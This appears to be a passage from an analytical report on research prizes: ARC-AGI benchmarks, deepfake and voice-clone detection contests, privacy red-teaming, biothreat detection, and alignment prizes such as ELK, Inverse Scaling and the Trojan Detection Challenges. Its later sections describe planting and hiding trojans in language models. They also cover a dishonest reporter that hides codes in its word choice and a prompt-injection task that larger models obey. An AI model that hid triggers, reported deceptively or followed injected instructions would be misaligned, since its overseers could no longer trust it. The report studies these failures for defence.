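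Some other high scores deserve more suspicion. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. Their system scored about 99% on the public games, but whenever it scored below 80 on a game, it played again with a stronger model and kept the better result. The 99% therefore doesn't reflect first attempts alone. They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol, without their system, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The public games may simply be easier, but either way a public score overstates how well a model would do on the semi-private games.

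NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, which again shows how much of a score can come from the software around a model.

### Paying for open and cheap methods

The prize therefore rewards people for reproducing, cheaply and in public, an ability that large companies may already sell. This is narrower than rewarding whoever reaches the goal first, but it is a reasonable use of prize money. Tufa Labs' winning program, which anyone can download and run offline, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's result with the standard software. The comparison is loose because the two systems played different hidden games and Tufa Labs could design its software for the contest.

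The rest of the money also rewards teams for sharing their work. The Foundation offered $75,000 in 2026 to teams that published their ARC-AGI-3 solutions by dates in June and September, so that others could build on them before the contest closed. It set aside $450,000 for papers, and ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* says that the accompanying code need not score well. The paper awards can therefore reward ideas that a threshold prize would miss. In 2025 the top paper award went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network of about 7 million parameters that scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the winning entry.

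The prize is a weak incentive for AI companies, because a company that spends billions of dollars on computing won't open its best model for $700,000. The companies tried the test anyway because a high ARC score is good publicity. In 2024 the Foundation ran a parallel leaderboard that allowed internet access and a thousand times the contest's computing budget, and at least seven well-funded start-ups began working on the problem that year. The published test probably did more than the prize money to attract them.

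### Reusing a test, and testing too little

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) gives reason to think that hidden tests hold up well. The researchers studied more than 100 Kaggle contests in which entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking used another part, which the organisers scored only once. If entrants had been tuning their programs to the visible scores, the leaders should have dropped sharply on the hidden part. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. The exceptions were mostly contests with small test sets, or with visible and hidden parts that differed.

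Picking the best of several scores overstates a program's ability more when the test set is small. Suppose a team submits twelve equally good programs, close to the average number for ARC Prize in 2026, and each would solve half of all possible puzzles. On a set of 120 puzzles, the standard deviation of each score is about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the twelve will on average look about 7 points better than it is. On a set of 10,000 questions, the gain would be less than one point. Real entries resemble one another, so the true gain is smaller in both cases. ARC's hidden sets are small because people have to invent every puzzle, so a separate private set is more important than in most Kaggle contests.

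The ARC results look much like those in the Kaggle study. Frieder's best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 75.56% on the leaderboard visible during the contest, while the winning private score was 72.56%. If that entry counted in the final ranking, it lost at least three points on the private games, which is a modest drop.

The Kaggle study's evidence that hidden tests work well is compatible with the Foundation's statement that its first two versions failed. The study measures whether entrants fitted the particular questions they had been scored on, by comparing their results on those questions and on hidden ones. Both sets normally come from the same source, so a program that has learned the quirks of that source does well on both, and the comparison cannot show that the source is too narrow. ARC-AGI-2's private score accurately measured how well programs solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it did not necessarily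 measure general reasoning.

Two very small programs have solved ARC puzzles, though neither could hold a conversation or fix a bug. Case and Danger built one with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing on each. They compare this with the top three private scores of 2025. Faisal reports that the other, a network with 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard.

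The Foundation can fairly reply that the same puzzles did detect something general. Ordinary language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew larger. Scores jumped in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering, and similar models went on to make coding agents useful. The test worked as a gauge for models built for other purposes, but a prize undermines that use by attracting people who build for the test. Government sponsors face the same problem, because they can learn much less from a specialised entry's winning score than from the same score by a general model.

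### Hidden sets, fresh tests and retirement

The Foundation's strongest protection is keeping the deciding questions offline, but this excludes every model that runs only on its maker's computers, including the best models. The semi-private set is a compromise, secure enough for a published comparison but too exposed to decide who gets $700,000. A government that wants to test commercial models would need its own secure machines and the makers' permission to install the models on them.

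Limiting submissions is simpler than replacing the test. Kaggle restricts how often a team can enter, and in 2026, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries over about seven months, an average of fewer than twelve each. Each entry returns a single score for a whole set of puzzles, so a team learns little about any one puzzle.

Neither measure helps once entrants can generate endless practice material in the same style. The organisers then need a different kind of test, much as DARPA's cyber organisers wrote new flaws by hand so that language models could not recall old ones. New material is expensive to produce. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation set up its own game studio, where each developer kept three or four games in production. It also wrote its own software to run the games after a commercial game engine proved too slow.

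Each version of the test has also lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted from 2019 until late 2024. By March 2026, a year after the second appeared, The Decoder described both as effectively saturated. On the third, the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 99.9% in early September, before the contest on it had closed. The rule that winners publish their code may shorten each version's useful life in the contest itself, since each year's entrants can start from the previous year's best program.

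The Foundation has responded by retiring tests on a schedule. Before the 2026 contest, it said that year would be the last for ARC-AGI-2. In the first quarter of 2027 it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas. Retiring tests makes progress harder to follow, because nobody can compare scores across versions. It is also awkward for a sponsor that has promised money for a particular score. The $700,000 for ARC-AGI-3 carries over to the next contest, and by then entrants will have had another year to study a test that commercial models have already beaten.

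## Prizes for detecting fake media and biological threats

Since 2019, several sponsors have offered prizes for protection against people who forge videos, clone voices or steal data. These people change their methods once someone learns to stop them. ARC Prize also has to replace its tests as entrants improve, but its puzzles don't change in response to the programs trying to solve them.

### Facebook's contest for spotting deepfakes

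A deepfake is a video, image or recording that a neural network has made or altered to show something that never happened. Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a private contest announced in September 2019, with partners in industry, universities and civil society, according to *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019). The partners included Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and the prizes totaled $1 million.

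*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook built the test. The company filmed 3,426 paid actors who agreed to have their faces altered, and used 960 of them in the finished dataset. Entrants received 119,154 ten-second clips to train on, of which 100,000 were fake. Most of the fakes came from the kind of face-swapping program hobbyists were using, and Facebook included some crude fakes on purpose.

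The contest ran on Kaggle. Results on a public test of 4,000 clips set the leaderboard rankings, and results on 10,000 hidden clips decided the prizes. Facebook made half of the hidden clips with actors who appeared in none of the other clips, and took the other half from the internet. It also added the logos of YouTube deepfake channels to some genuine videos, to catch any program that had learned to treat the logos as a sign of a fake.

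Each program gave a probability that a clip was fake. Facebook ranked the programs by log loss, which is the average of

−ln(probability the program gave to the correct answer)

Lower scores are better, and a program that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. The top three of 2,114 teams got these results on the hidden clips.

| Team | Overall | Facebook's own clips | Internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
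| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |

A loss of 0.198 means that the winning program typically gave the correct answer a probability of 82%. On internet videos the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. NTechLab was the best of the three on Facebook's clips, but on internet videos it did worse than a program that always answered 50%. The internet half of the test therefore decided the order of the top three. Facebook reported that the best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%, and that the winner's accuracy on the hidden test was 65.18%. *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021) gives the higher figure as the contest's result.

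Dolhansky and colleagues see the results more favourably, pointing out that the best programs reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet videos. AUC is the chance that a program rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The programs had learned something that applied to these videos, but not enough for a platform to act on their ratings without a person checking.

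The scoring also didn't match what a platform needs. Dolhansky and colleagues write that fewer than one in a million uploads may be fake, so false alarms matter most. They still ranked entries by log loss, on a test in which half the clips were fake, because a measure that gave more weight to false alarms produced tiny, noisy scores.

### How detectors do on newer fakes

Facebook's fakes swapped one face for another in real footage. Current generators make the whole scene from a written description or a single picture, and detectors have not kept up. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on material in 52 languages that circulated online in 2024. Their AUC was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts.

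Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent generators to make 2,420 silent clips of people speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real ones. Nine published detectors had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier face-swap collection, but 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. One of them scored 0.35 on fakes from commercial generators, meaning it usually rated a fake as more likely to be real than a real clip. People correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real clips.

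All nine detectors were trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019, so this result shows how badly detectors age rather than the best anyone could do now. A regularly updated detector does better. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report that a product from their own company, BitMind, achieved an AUC of 0.822 on the videos of *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, against 0.79 for the best commercial rival. When set to flag only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes.

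At that setting, a platform with 100 fakes among 100,000 videos would flag 24 fakes and 999 genuine videos. The same product scores 0.947 on the old Facebook set, but Facebook released only the half of its hidden test that it had made itself, so later scores on that set don't cover the internet videos that the 2020 winners did poorly on.

### The Voice Cloning Challenge

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ran a much cheaper contest to combat voice cloning. Criminals can copy a voice from a short recording and use it to ask a relative for money or an employee for a bank transfer. In November 2023 the FTC asked for ideas to prevent this, detect it during a call, or identify a cloned voice afterwards. The prizes totalled $35,000, and organisations with ten or more employees could win only an award without prize money.

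Under the FTC's rules, entrants sent a description of up to ten pages and, if they wished, a five-minute video. Three outside judges marked the finalists out of 100:

- 50 points for how well the idea would work and how easily someone could deploy it
- 20 points for putting the burden on companies instead of consumers
- 30 points for resilience as cloning improves, including how easily criminals could get around it

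Few of the prizes described so far have a resilience criterion. The rules included a warning that the real test is whether "bad actors" can break a system, but the judges had to assess resilience from documents and whatever test results the entrants supplied. An entry also needed only to score above zero in each category, so, as in the Manchester Prize, high marks elsewhere could make up for a very low mark for resilience.

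In April 2024 the FTC divided the money among three entries. They have fared differently since.

**AI Detect**, from the small Maryland company OmniSpeech, looks for differences between human and synthetic speech. It went on sale in Zoom's app marketplace in early 2026 and marks each voice in a meeting green, yellow or red, according to the University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection* (2026). The university says the tool can detect speech from cloning systems it has never encountered, but gives no error rates.

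**DeFake**, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds inaudible distortions to a recording to make the voice harder to clone. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested protections of this kind in *De-AntiFake* and found that determined attackers could remove much of the effect. This weakness is hard to fix because a speaker can't improve the protection on a recording that criminals have already downloaded.

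**OriginStory**, led by Visar Berisha of Arizona State University, verifies real speech instead of detecting fakes. It measures signals from the speaker's body during recording and attaches proof that a living person spoke. In Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, Berisha describes an interviewer who exposed a face-swapping job applicant by asking the applicant to wave a hand in front of their face. Two months later the trick no longer worked. OriginStory does not depend on flaws in the fakes, but its later prototype needs an added radar sensor, whereas the winning entry proposed sensors already built into many devices. The prototype works well in controlled settings, and its makers are trying to shrink it.

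The unpaid award went to Pindrop, which already sold voice authentication to banks. It released a detector for AI speech in August 2024, according to The Star's *Is that voice real or AI?* (2024). The prize can't have done much to bring about that product, and $35,000 would not have paid for developing any of the others. It probably brought the small teams publicity. The FTC expected only a range of partial answers. It wrote in *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) that there was "no silver bullet" and that it would also use the law against companies and fraudsters.

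### Paying people to break the entries

The American and British governments had already run a contest with a more demanding test. Their privacy-enhancing technologies prizes, launched in July 2022, offered a combined $1.6 million for work on federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each organisation trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal private information, so entrants had to add further protection.

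Entrants could work on spotting suspicious bank payments or on predicting who would catch an infection. The data were artificial, and for the infection task the organisers supplied a simulated epidemic among 7.7 million people in Virginia.

In the last phase, separate teams tried to extract private information from the finalists' systems. The American side paid these attackers $120,000 of its $675,000, according to *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* by NIST, the US standards agency that co-sponsored the challenge. Attackers could study the entrants' papers from November 2022. In February 2023 they had two and a half weeks with the full code of the seven American finalists, according to Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. On the British side, attackers also received the trained models and every message the simulated organisations had exchanged, according to DrivenData's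 *Problem Description*.

The British judges gave an attack up to 40 points for how completely it broke a privacy claim, 30 for realism, 20 for whether it would work on other systems and 10 for novelty. In both countries, the findings informed the final ranking of the systems.

Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023) write in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that the ETH Zurich team, which won the American attackers' prize, "managed to significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated". In the banking task, the team could recover a confidential mark on customers' accounts with almost perfect accuracy. In the epidemic task, it showed that the systems predicted no better than models each region could have trained alone with more privacy. Many systems were flawed because their builders had misunderstood the requirements. Anthony Cardillo, who came second, worked alone and read the source code line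 by line, looking for small mistakes in otherwise sound techniques.

The sponsors still paid the entrants in full because the contest was a tournament, which had to have a winner. A confidentiality agreement kept the ETH team from publishing details, so outsiders cannot tell which winning systems it broke or whether anyone repaired them.

### What an attack finds that a dataset cannot

A fixed dataset measures a system's average performance against methods the organisers thought of. Suppose a detector catches every fake from nine generators and none from a tenth. If the test has equal numbers of fakes from each, the detector scores 90%. A forger who tries all ten will then use only the tenth, and the detector will catch none of the fakes. An attacker in a contest searches for that generator in the same way and gets paid for finding it.

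Privacy shows the difference even more clearly, because a dataset of past leaks would reveal little about what a clever person could infer from a new system. Liu and Smith's team, puffle, won $100,000 for an epidemic model that used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can be sure whether a particular person's record was in the data. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called ε. Roughly, one person's record can change the odds of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. Liu and Smith (2023) write in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* that the team chose an ε above 500 for the contest, which makes the factor more than 200 digits long.

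That is worthless as a mathematical guarantee. The noise may still have hidden individuals well in practice, as Liu and Smith intended, but the only way to find out would be to try to identify them. In a contest forum thread, *Questions about adversary model, formality of security proofs expected, performance metrics*, the organisers had told entrants that if attackers found no fault in two similar systems, the one with the more formal proof should score better. But accuracy, efficiency and ease of use also counted, and strong noise would have made the predictions worse.

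The main argument against attack phases is that their results are hard to compare. Each attacking team in Britain received at most five systems, so a weak system could do well because its attackers were weak. A system that survives two and a half weeks of attacks may also be broken a few days later. Rewards can also distort the attacks. Dekoninck and Dimitrov warn that a team whose only aim is to break systems will produce results as biased as the builder's own.

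A sensible contest uses both methods, as this one did by measuring accuracy on a common dataset and having attackers test the privacy claims. Facebook could have added a similar phase by giving the leading detectors to people who made deepfakes and paying them for each deepfake the detectors missed.

### Looking for biological threats that nobody has catalogued

In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened a prize called "Ready, Set…ID the Biothreat" for algorithms that flag known, novel or unknown biological threats in the mixed genetic material of environmental samples. Existing methods mostly look for matches in a library of known organisms, and DHS argues that this is no longer enough when people can design threats by computer.

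DHS named eight finalists on 17 November, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). Each receives up to $10,000 for the first stage. Up to three will then receive up to $75,000 each and compete for a grand prize of up to $450,000, a second prize of up to $150,000 and honourable mentions worth up to $74,990 in total. These awards add up to the advertised $999,990 only if ten teams pass the first stage. With eight finalists, the maximum is $20,000 lower, so DHS may have expected more good entries.

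The finalists' announcement does not explain how DHS will test whether the algorithms can detect unknown threats. Organisers of any detection contest can partly test this by keeping every example of some kinds of target away from the entrants, then scoring the algorithms on those kinds. Facebook did this on a small scale when it put fakes from one extra method into its public test. Organisers can also use material collected after entries close, and add many ordinary samples to count false alarms.

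The number of held-out categories matters more than the number of samples. If an algorithm catches all of ten unseen categories, the organisers can be 95% confident only that it would catch at least 74% of similar ones (0.05^(1/10) = 0.74). Catching all of thirty would raise that to 90%, while a thousand extra samples from the same ten categories would hardly change the 74% figure. These figures apply only to threats that resemble the ones the organisers invented, because a contest cannot include threats that nobody has thought of.

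False alarms are harder to tolerate in detecting biological threats than on a video platform. DHS wants to monitor continuous streams of sensor data. A system that checked 1,000 samples a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, and officials would soon stop responding.

An open attack phase like the one in the privacy contest would be dangerous, because paying outsiders to find what the algorithms miss would produce a list of ways to escape detection. Organisers can keep that work inside a secure laboratory and use simulated data. DARPA used simulated data in a 2026 contest on tracing where biological material came from. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared all the data, and no team needed a real pathogen. The test material also has to be good. Yandell reports in *Complaints About Government Contest* that entrants in an earlier $1 million Pentagon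 prize for identifying species in raw DNA data criticised its organisation and scoring.

### After the money is paid

A fake-media detector starts to lose value on the day its prize is awarded, because forgers can test their work against it and keep what passes. Publishing the winning code, as ARC Prize requires, makes this easier, and the five best teams in Facebook's contest put their code online. By contrast, a desert does not change in response to a robot crossing it, and a repaired software flaw generally stays repaired.

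A detector that relies on the mistakes of current generators stops working once someone fixes them. Sound cryptography can stay secure after its code is published, so the American sponsors of the privacy prizes could safely set aside $140,000 for teams that released their code. The main risk is faulty implementation, which an attack phase can reveal before the sponsor pays.

BitMind builds its detection product from a continuous competition on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Some participants earn money by making fakes and others by detecting them. The organisers refresh the test material about every four hours, and only the winner of each detection round earns money.

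Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of a detector on media from generators that the first version had never trained on. AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video between a November version and the April 2026 version. The gain shows that fresh training data helps, but not that a contest is the cheapest way to get it, since a company could collect new fakes itself. The sponsor of such a contest also has to keep paying, and some of its money goes to people who make more convincing forgeries.

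## Private prizes for alignment and interpretability

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment prizes have to address faults in the model itself, which sponsors often cannot describe in advance, whereas the contests on fake media and data theft dealt with outside attackers.

Since 2022, private sponsors of alignment and interpretability prizes have chosen winners in three ways. Experts judge the entries, or a program scores them against an answer key. The third way is blind detection, in which one group hides a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

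| Prize | Winning condition | Entries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | Expert judgement | 197 proposals | $274,000 paid |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Expert judgement, based on measurements | 99 datasets | $55,000 paid out of a possible $250,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | Automatic score | 1,210, from 70 teams | Purse from Open Philanthropy |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | Automatic score | 188 and 121 participants in its two trojan contests | $30,000 for each contest |
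| Martian's interpretability prize, 2025–26 | Expert judgement | Not known | $1 million in grants and prizes |
| Schmidt Sciences programme, 2026 | Blind detection | Not known | Up to $25,000 for each team that hides lies |

### Written proposals that experts tried to break

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit with no connection to ARC Prize, ran a contest in January and February 2022 on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to train a model to answer a question honestly when it already holds the right answer.

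The standard example is a diamond in a room with a camera. One model, the predictor, learns to forecast what the camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, the predictor's internal state may still reflect the theft. Developers then train a second model, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions about the room. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A "direct translator", which reports what the predictor's state contains, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe, would do equally well on those cases because their answers differ only when the person would be wrong.

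The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to describe a way of training the reporter that would produce the translator, but not to build anything. The organisers listed nine features of a hard case, such as a simulator that needs far less computation than a translator. They then tried to break each proposal by imagining a situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled every difficulty on the list, so that the judges had to think of a new one. A promising idea that was new to the organisers, or that took a new idea to break, could earn $50,000. When several people sent in similar ideas, the organisers could publish a counterexample that later entries also had to handle, so the standard could rise during the contest.

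The Alignment Research Center held a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people won a total of $70,000 from the first 30 proposals judged. The contest received 197 proposals overall, and *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the maximum prize of $50,000, and the organisers described a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

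Small differences in the judges' reasoning decided who got a prize and who got an honourable mention. The largest group of winners suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task, because they expected true answers to be the most useful. A dishonest reporter could defeat this by hiding a code in its choice of words. The judges thought this would always be possible, so proposals with this weakness received only $1,000. Other entrants prevented it by limiting how the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. To defeat these proposals, the judges had to imagine a reporter that hid its code in facts nobody could check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a real extra assumption, so these entrants won prizes.

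Sam Marks won with a different idea, which was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely moved. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The room has hardly changed between the last two attempts, but a human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

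This kind of judging rewards careful argument about methods that nobody can test yet. But a proposal's survival shows only that the judges did not think of a way it would fail, and the contest did not test whether the failures they imagined occur in real models. The organisers acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". They also admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

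Most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, so the contest produced fewer new ideas than one might expect from the number of prizes. This was partly deliberate, because a major purpose of the contest was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute. The Alignment Research Center later published a paper on a mathematical problem that it called central to its approach to ELK.

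### Tasks that bigger models do worse

Language models generally get better at most tasks as developers train them with more data and computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid for examples of tasks on which larger models did worse, because such tasks might reveal that training teaches models something their developers do not want. For example, a model asked for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow" should write "heavy". Larger models more often wrote "fonder", because they had learned the saying more thoroughly.

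*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the prize's rules. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, graphs of how well OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes answered them, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. This was an unusual held-out test because it hid the models instead of the questions. It stopped entrants from choosing questions that exploited quirks of GPT-3.

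The organisers also paid contractors to answer a sample of questions from each winning dataset, and the contractors agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time. Without this check, an entrant could have swapped the "true" and "false" labels on a set of easy questions, and larger models would have appeared to do worse.

The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. They received 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second, and entrants could use feedback from the first round to improve their work. They awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no grand or second prizes. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many tasks showed the trend but did not convincingly demonstrate that it would cause harm in real use.

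The unpaid $200,000 shows how a threshold can protect a sponsor. The organisers had offered more money for important failures than for curiosities, and they kept the money when they received only curiosities. But deciding which failures were important took judgement that an automatic score could not have replaced.

Results from after the contest only partly support the findings from the winning tasks. McKenzie and colleagues obtained results for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, on five of those tasks and took its result on a sixth from OpenAI's report.

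| Winning task | What the model has to do | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Worse than guessing, and worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Mixed |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise that a logical conclusion is valid | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Good |
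| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation that follows misleading examples | Nearly perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome | 100% |

GPT-4 did well on four of the six tasks within months of the contest's end. Another group found that performance on seven of the 11 tasks recovered at the largest sizes of Google's PaLM models. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of those seven, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

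Modus Tollens also had a design fault. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so most models scored about 100% or about 0%. A model that changed its habitual answer from "yes" to "no" would have produced the same downward trend without reasoning any worse.

The results stop at GPT-4, and much stronger models have appeared since. People find these tasks easy, so many of the remaining failures have probably disappeared. A perfect score from a 2026 model would be weak evidence of this, though, because the organisers published the winning datasets and the model might have trained on them. McKenzie and colleagues thought the failure on the Prompt Injection task was especially likely to last. In this task, a model has to capitalise sentences, one of which contains a new instruction. The smallest models could not do the task, somewhat larger ones did it properly, and still larger ones increasingly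 obeyed the inserted instruction.

A sponsor who offers a prize for finding a failure gets a description of current models, which can quickly go out of date. That description may still be worth $5,000. The reversals were also useful because they showed that trends among small models can fail to hold in large ones.

### Planted behaviours with an answer key

A trojan is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier could work normally except that it labels any picture with a small patch of coloured dots as an "8". In this kind of planted-behaviour test, the organisers know the right answer because they planted the trojan, so they can score entries automatically.

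*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the first contest, held in 2022. The organisers trained thousands of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, traffic signs and other pictures. For the main detection track they made 3,000 networks, half of them with trojans, and gave entrants 1,000 of the 3,000 with labels to learn from. Other tracks asked entrants to work out what a trojan did, to find its trigger, or to build trojans that detectors would miss. In the final round, entrants had to find trojans made with one of the best hiding methods from that last track.

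An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The trigger score is the area that the guessed and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover.

| Track | Measure | Best standard method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the label a trojan produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Find the trigger patch | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Hide trojans from detectors | AUC of the best detector, lower is better | 0.739 | 0.493 |
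| Final round: detect the hidden trojans | AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

The results are good news for defenders, since new detectors built for the purpose caught trojans that had evaded every standard detector. As in other contests, though, the winning condition did not quite match the goal. In the detection track, the team Exness computed simple statistics for each layer of a network, of the kind that could summarise any long list of numbers, and trained a small program to tell clean networks from tampered ones. This method detects that someone has altered a network but does not explain what the alteration does. Entrants did worst in the track for finding the trigger, which comes closest to interpretability.

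Exness's method also depended on having hundreds of labelled networks built in the same way, which someone who downloads a single model from the internet doesn't have. Entrants could therefore overfit to the organisers' way of planting trojans, and most winning entries used different methods for different kinds of network.

The hiding track had a loophole too. The organisers scored hidden trojans by how low they drove the detectors' AUC, so entrants had a reason to push it below 0.5. But a detector with an AUC of 0.2 is useful, because reversing its answers gives 0.8. After allowing for this, Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning trojans were still harder to detect than the standard ones.

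### Language models and the triggers nobody found

The 2023 contest moved to language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes two tracks, one for discovering planted triggers and one for making a safety-trained model misbehave. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward for each model size within a track.

In the trojan track, the organisers had trained a model to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to any of ten secret phrases. Entrants received this model, the original version, the full list of outputs, and the phrases for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 phrases for the other 80.

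Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe their team's results in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. The team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger. Entrants were scored on how often their phrases produced the right output and how closely those phrases matched the planted ones. The team's phrases produced the right output 97% and 98% of the time, but no team scored above 17% for matching the planted phrases, and random text would have scored about 14 to 16%. The entrants had found other phrases that happened to produce the same outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, also examine how hard it is to tell intended triggers from unintended ones.

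If the two parts of the score had counted equally, a team with 98% on outputs and 17% on matching would have scored 57.5%, and a team that understood the tampering perfectly would have scored 100%. If the organisers had not measured matching, the leading teams would have looked almost perfect, and no one would know that the contest's main goal was not met.

The other track needed human judges. Mazeika (2023) told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that the organisers had ranked its top ten teams by manual scores, while the trojan ranking remained automatic. They also planned to release the planted triggers, which would let researchers study the failures but make the same models useless as a hidden test.

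### Behaviours that nobody planted

Neither contest tested whether the winning methods could find a behaviour that had arisen by itself, because the organisers could score only what they had planted. There are reasons to doubt that the methods would transfer to unplanted behaviours.

The best detector of 2022 learned to tell clean networks from tampered ones. If a model learns to flatter users during ordinary training because people rated flattering answers higher, there are no otherwise identical clean models to compare it with. The entrants of 2023 also had advantages that an investigator would lack. According to Straznickas and colleagues, the entrants knew the exact outputs to look for and some of the triggers, and had access to the model before the tampering. Straznickas and colleagues add that, under some cryptographic assumptions, finding a well-hidden trojan could be impossible. They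 think detecting whether someone has corrupted a model is probably much easier than reconstructing the exact trigger, but the 2023 contest did not focus on detection.

Planted behaviours still have an advantage over natural faults, because the sponsor knows the right answer. If a method cannot find a behaviour that somebody planted, there is little reason to trust it to find one that nobody knows about. Success is weaker evidence, since the method may depend on how the organisers planted the behaviour.

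### Martian's four problems

Martian, a company that does interpretability research, offered $1 million in grants and prizes for work in the field, with applications due by 1 February 2026. Instead of a test, it set out four complaints that a sceptic could make about interpretability:

- Findings often fail to generalise beyond the narrow cases that researchers tried.
- Engineers rarely use the tools, and simple methods often beat them on practical tasks.
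- Explanations are incomplete, covering one small behaviour and breaking when the task changes slightly.
- Methods do not scale, because detailed analysis of even a tiny model takes enormous human effort.

Martian said it would base awards on how much progress a paper made on these problems. It focused on models that write code because anyone can run a program, inspect what it does at each step and often check whether it is correct. An explanation of how a model wrote a program is therefore easier to test than one of how it wrote an essay.

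In its prize criteria, Martian warned against comparing interpretability methods only with one another, because the best of several weak methods can still be useless. It wanted them compared with simple alternatives, such as changing the prompt or retraining the model, and it counted interpretability as successful only if its tools worked best. Without this requirement, an interpretability prize could easily go to an appealing explanation that has no practical use. Martian also suggested planting secret knowledge in a model and testing whether a method can recover it.

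Martian's description gives no scoring weights, pass mark or date for the awards, and it does not explain how judges would compare a mathematical theory with a debugging tool. The open-ended terms leave room for results that no benchmark anticipates, but outsiders could not check the ranking. No winners were known by early December 2026, so nobody can yet judge whether the prize led to work that would not have happened without it.

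### Hiding lies from the people who look for them

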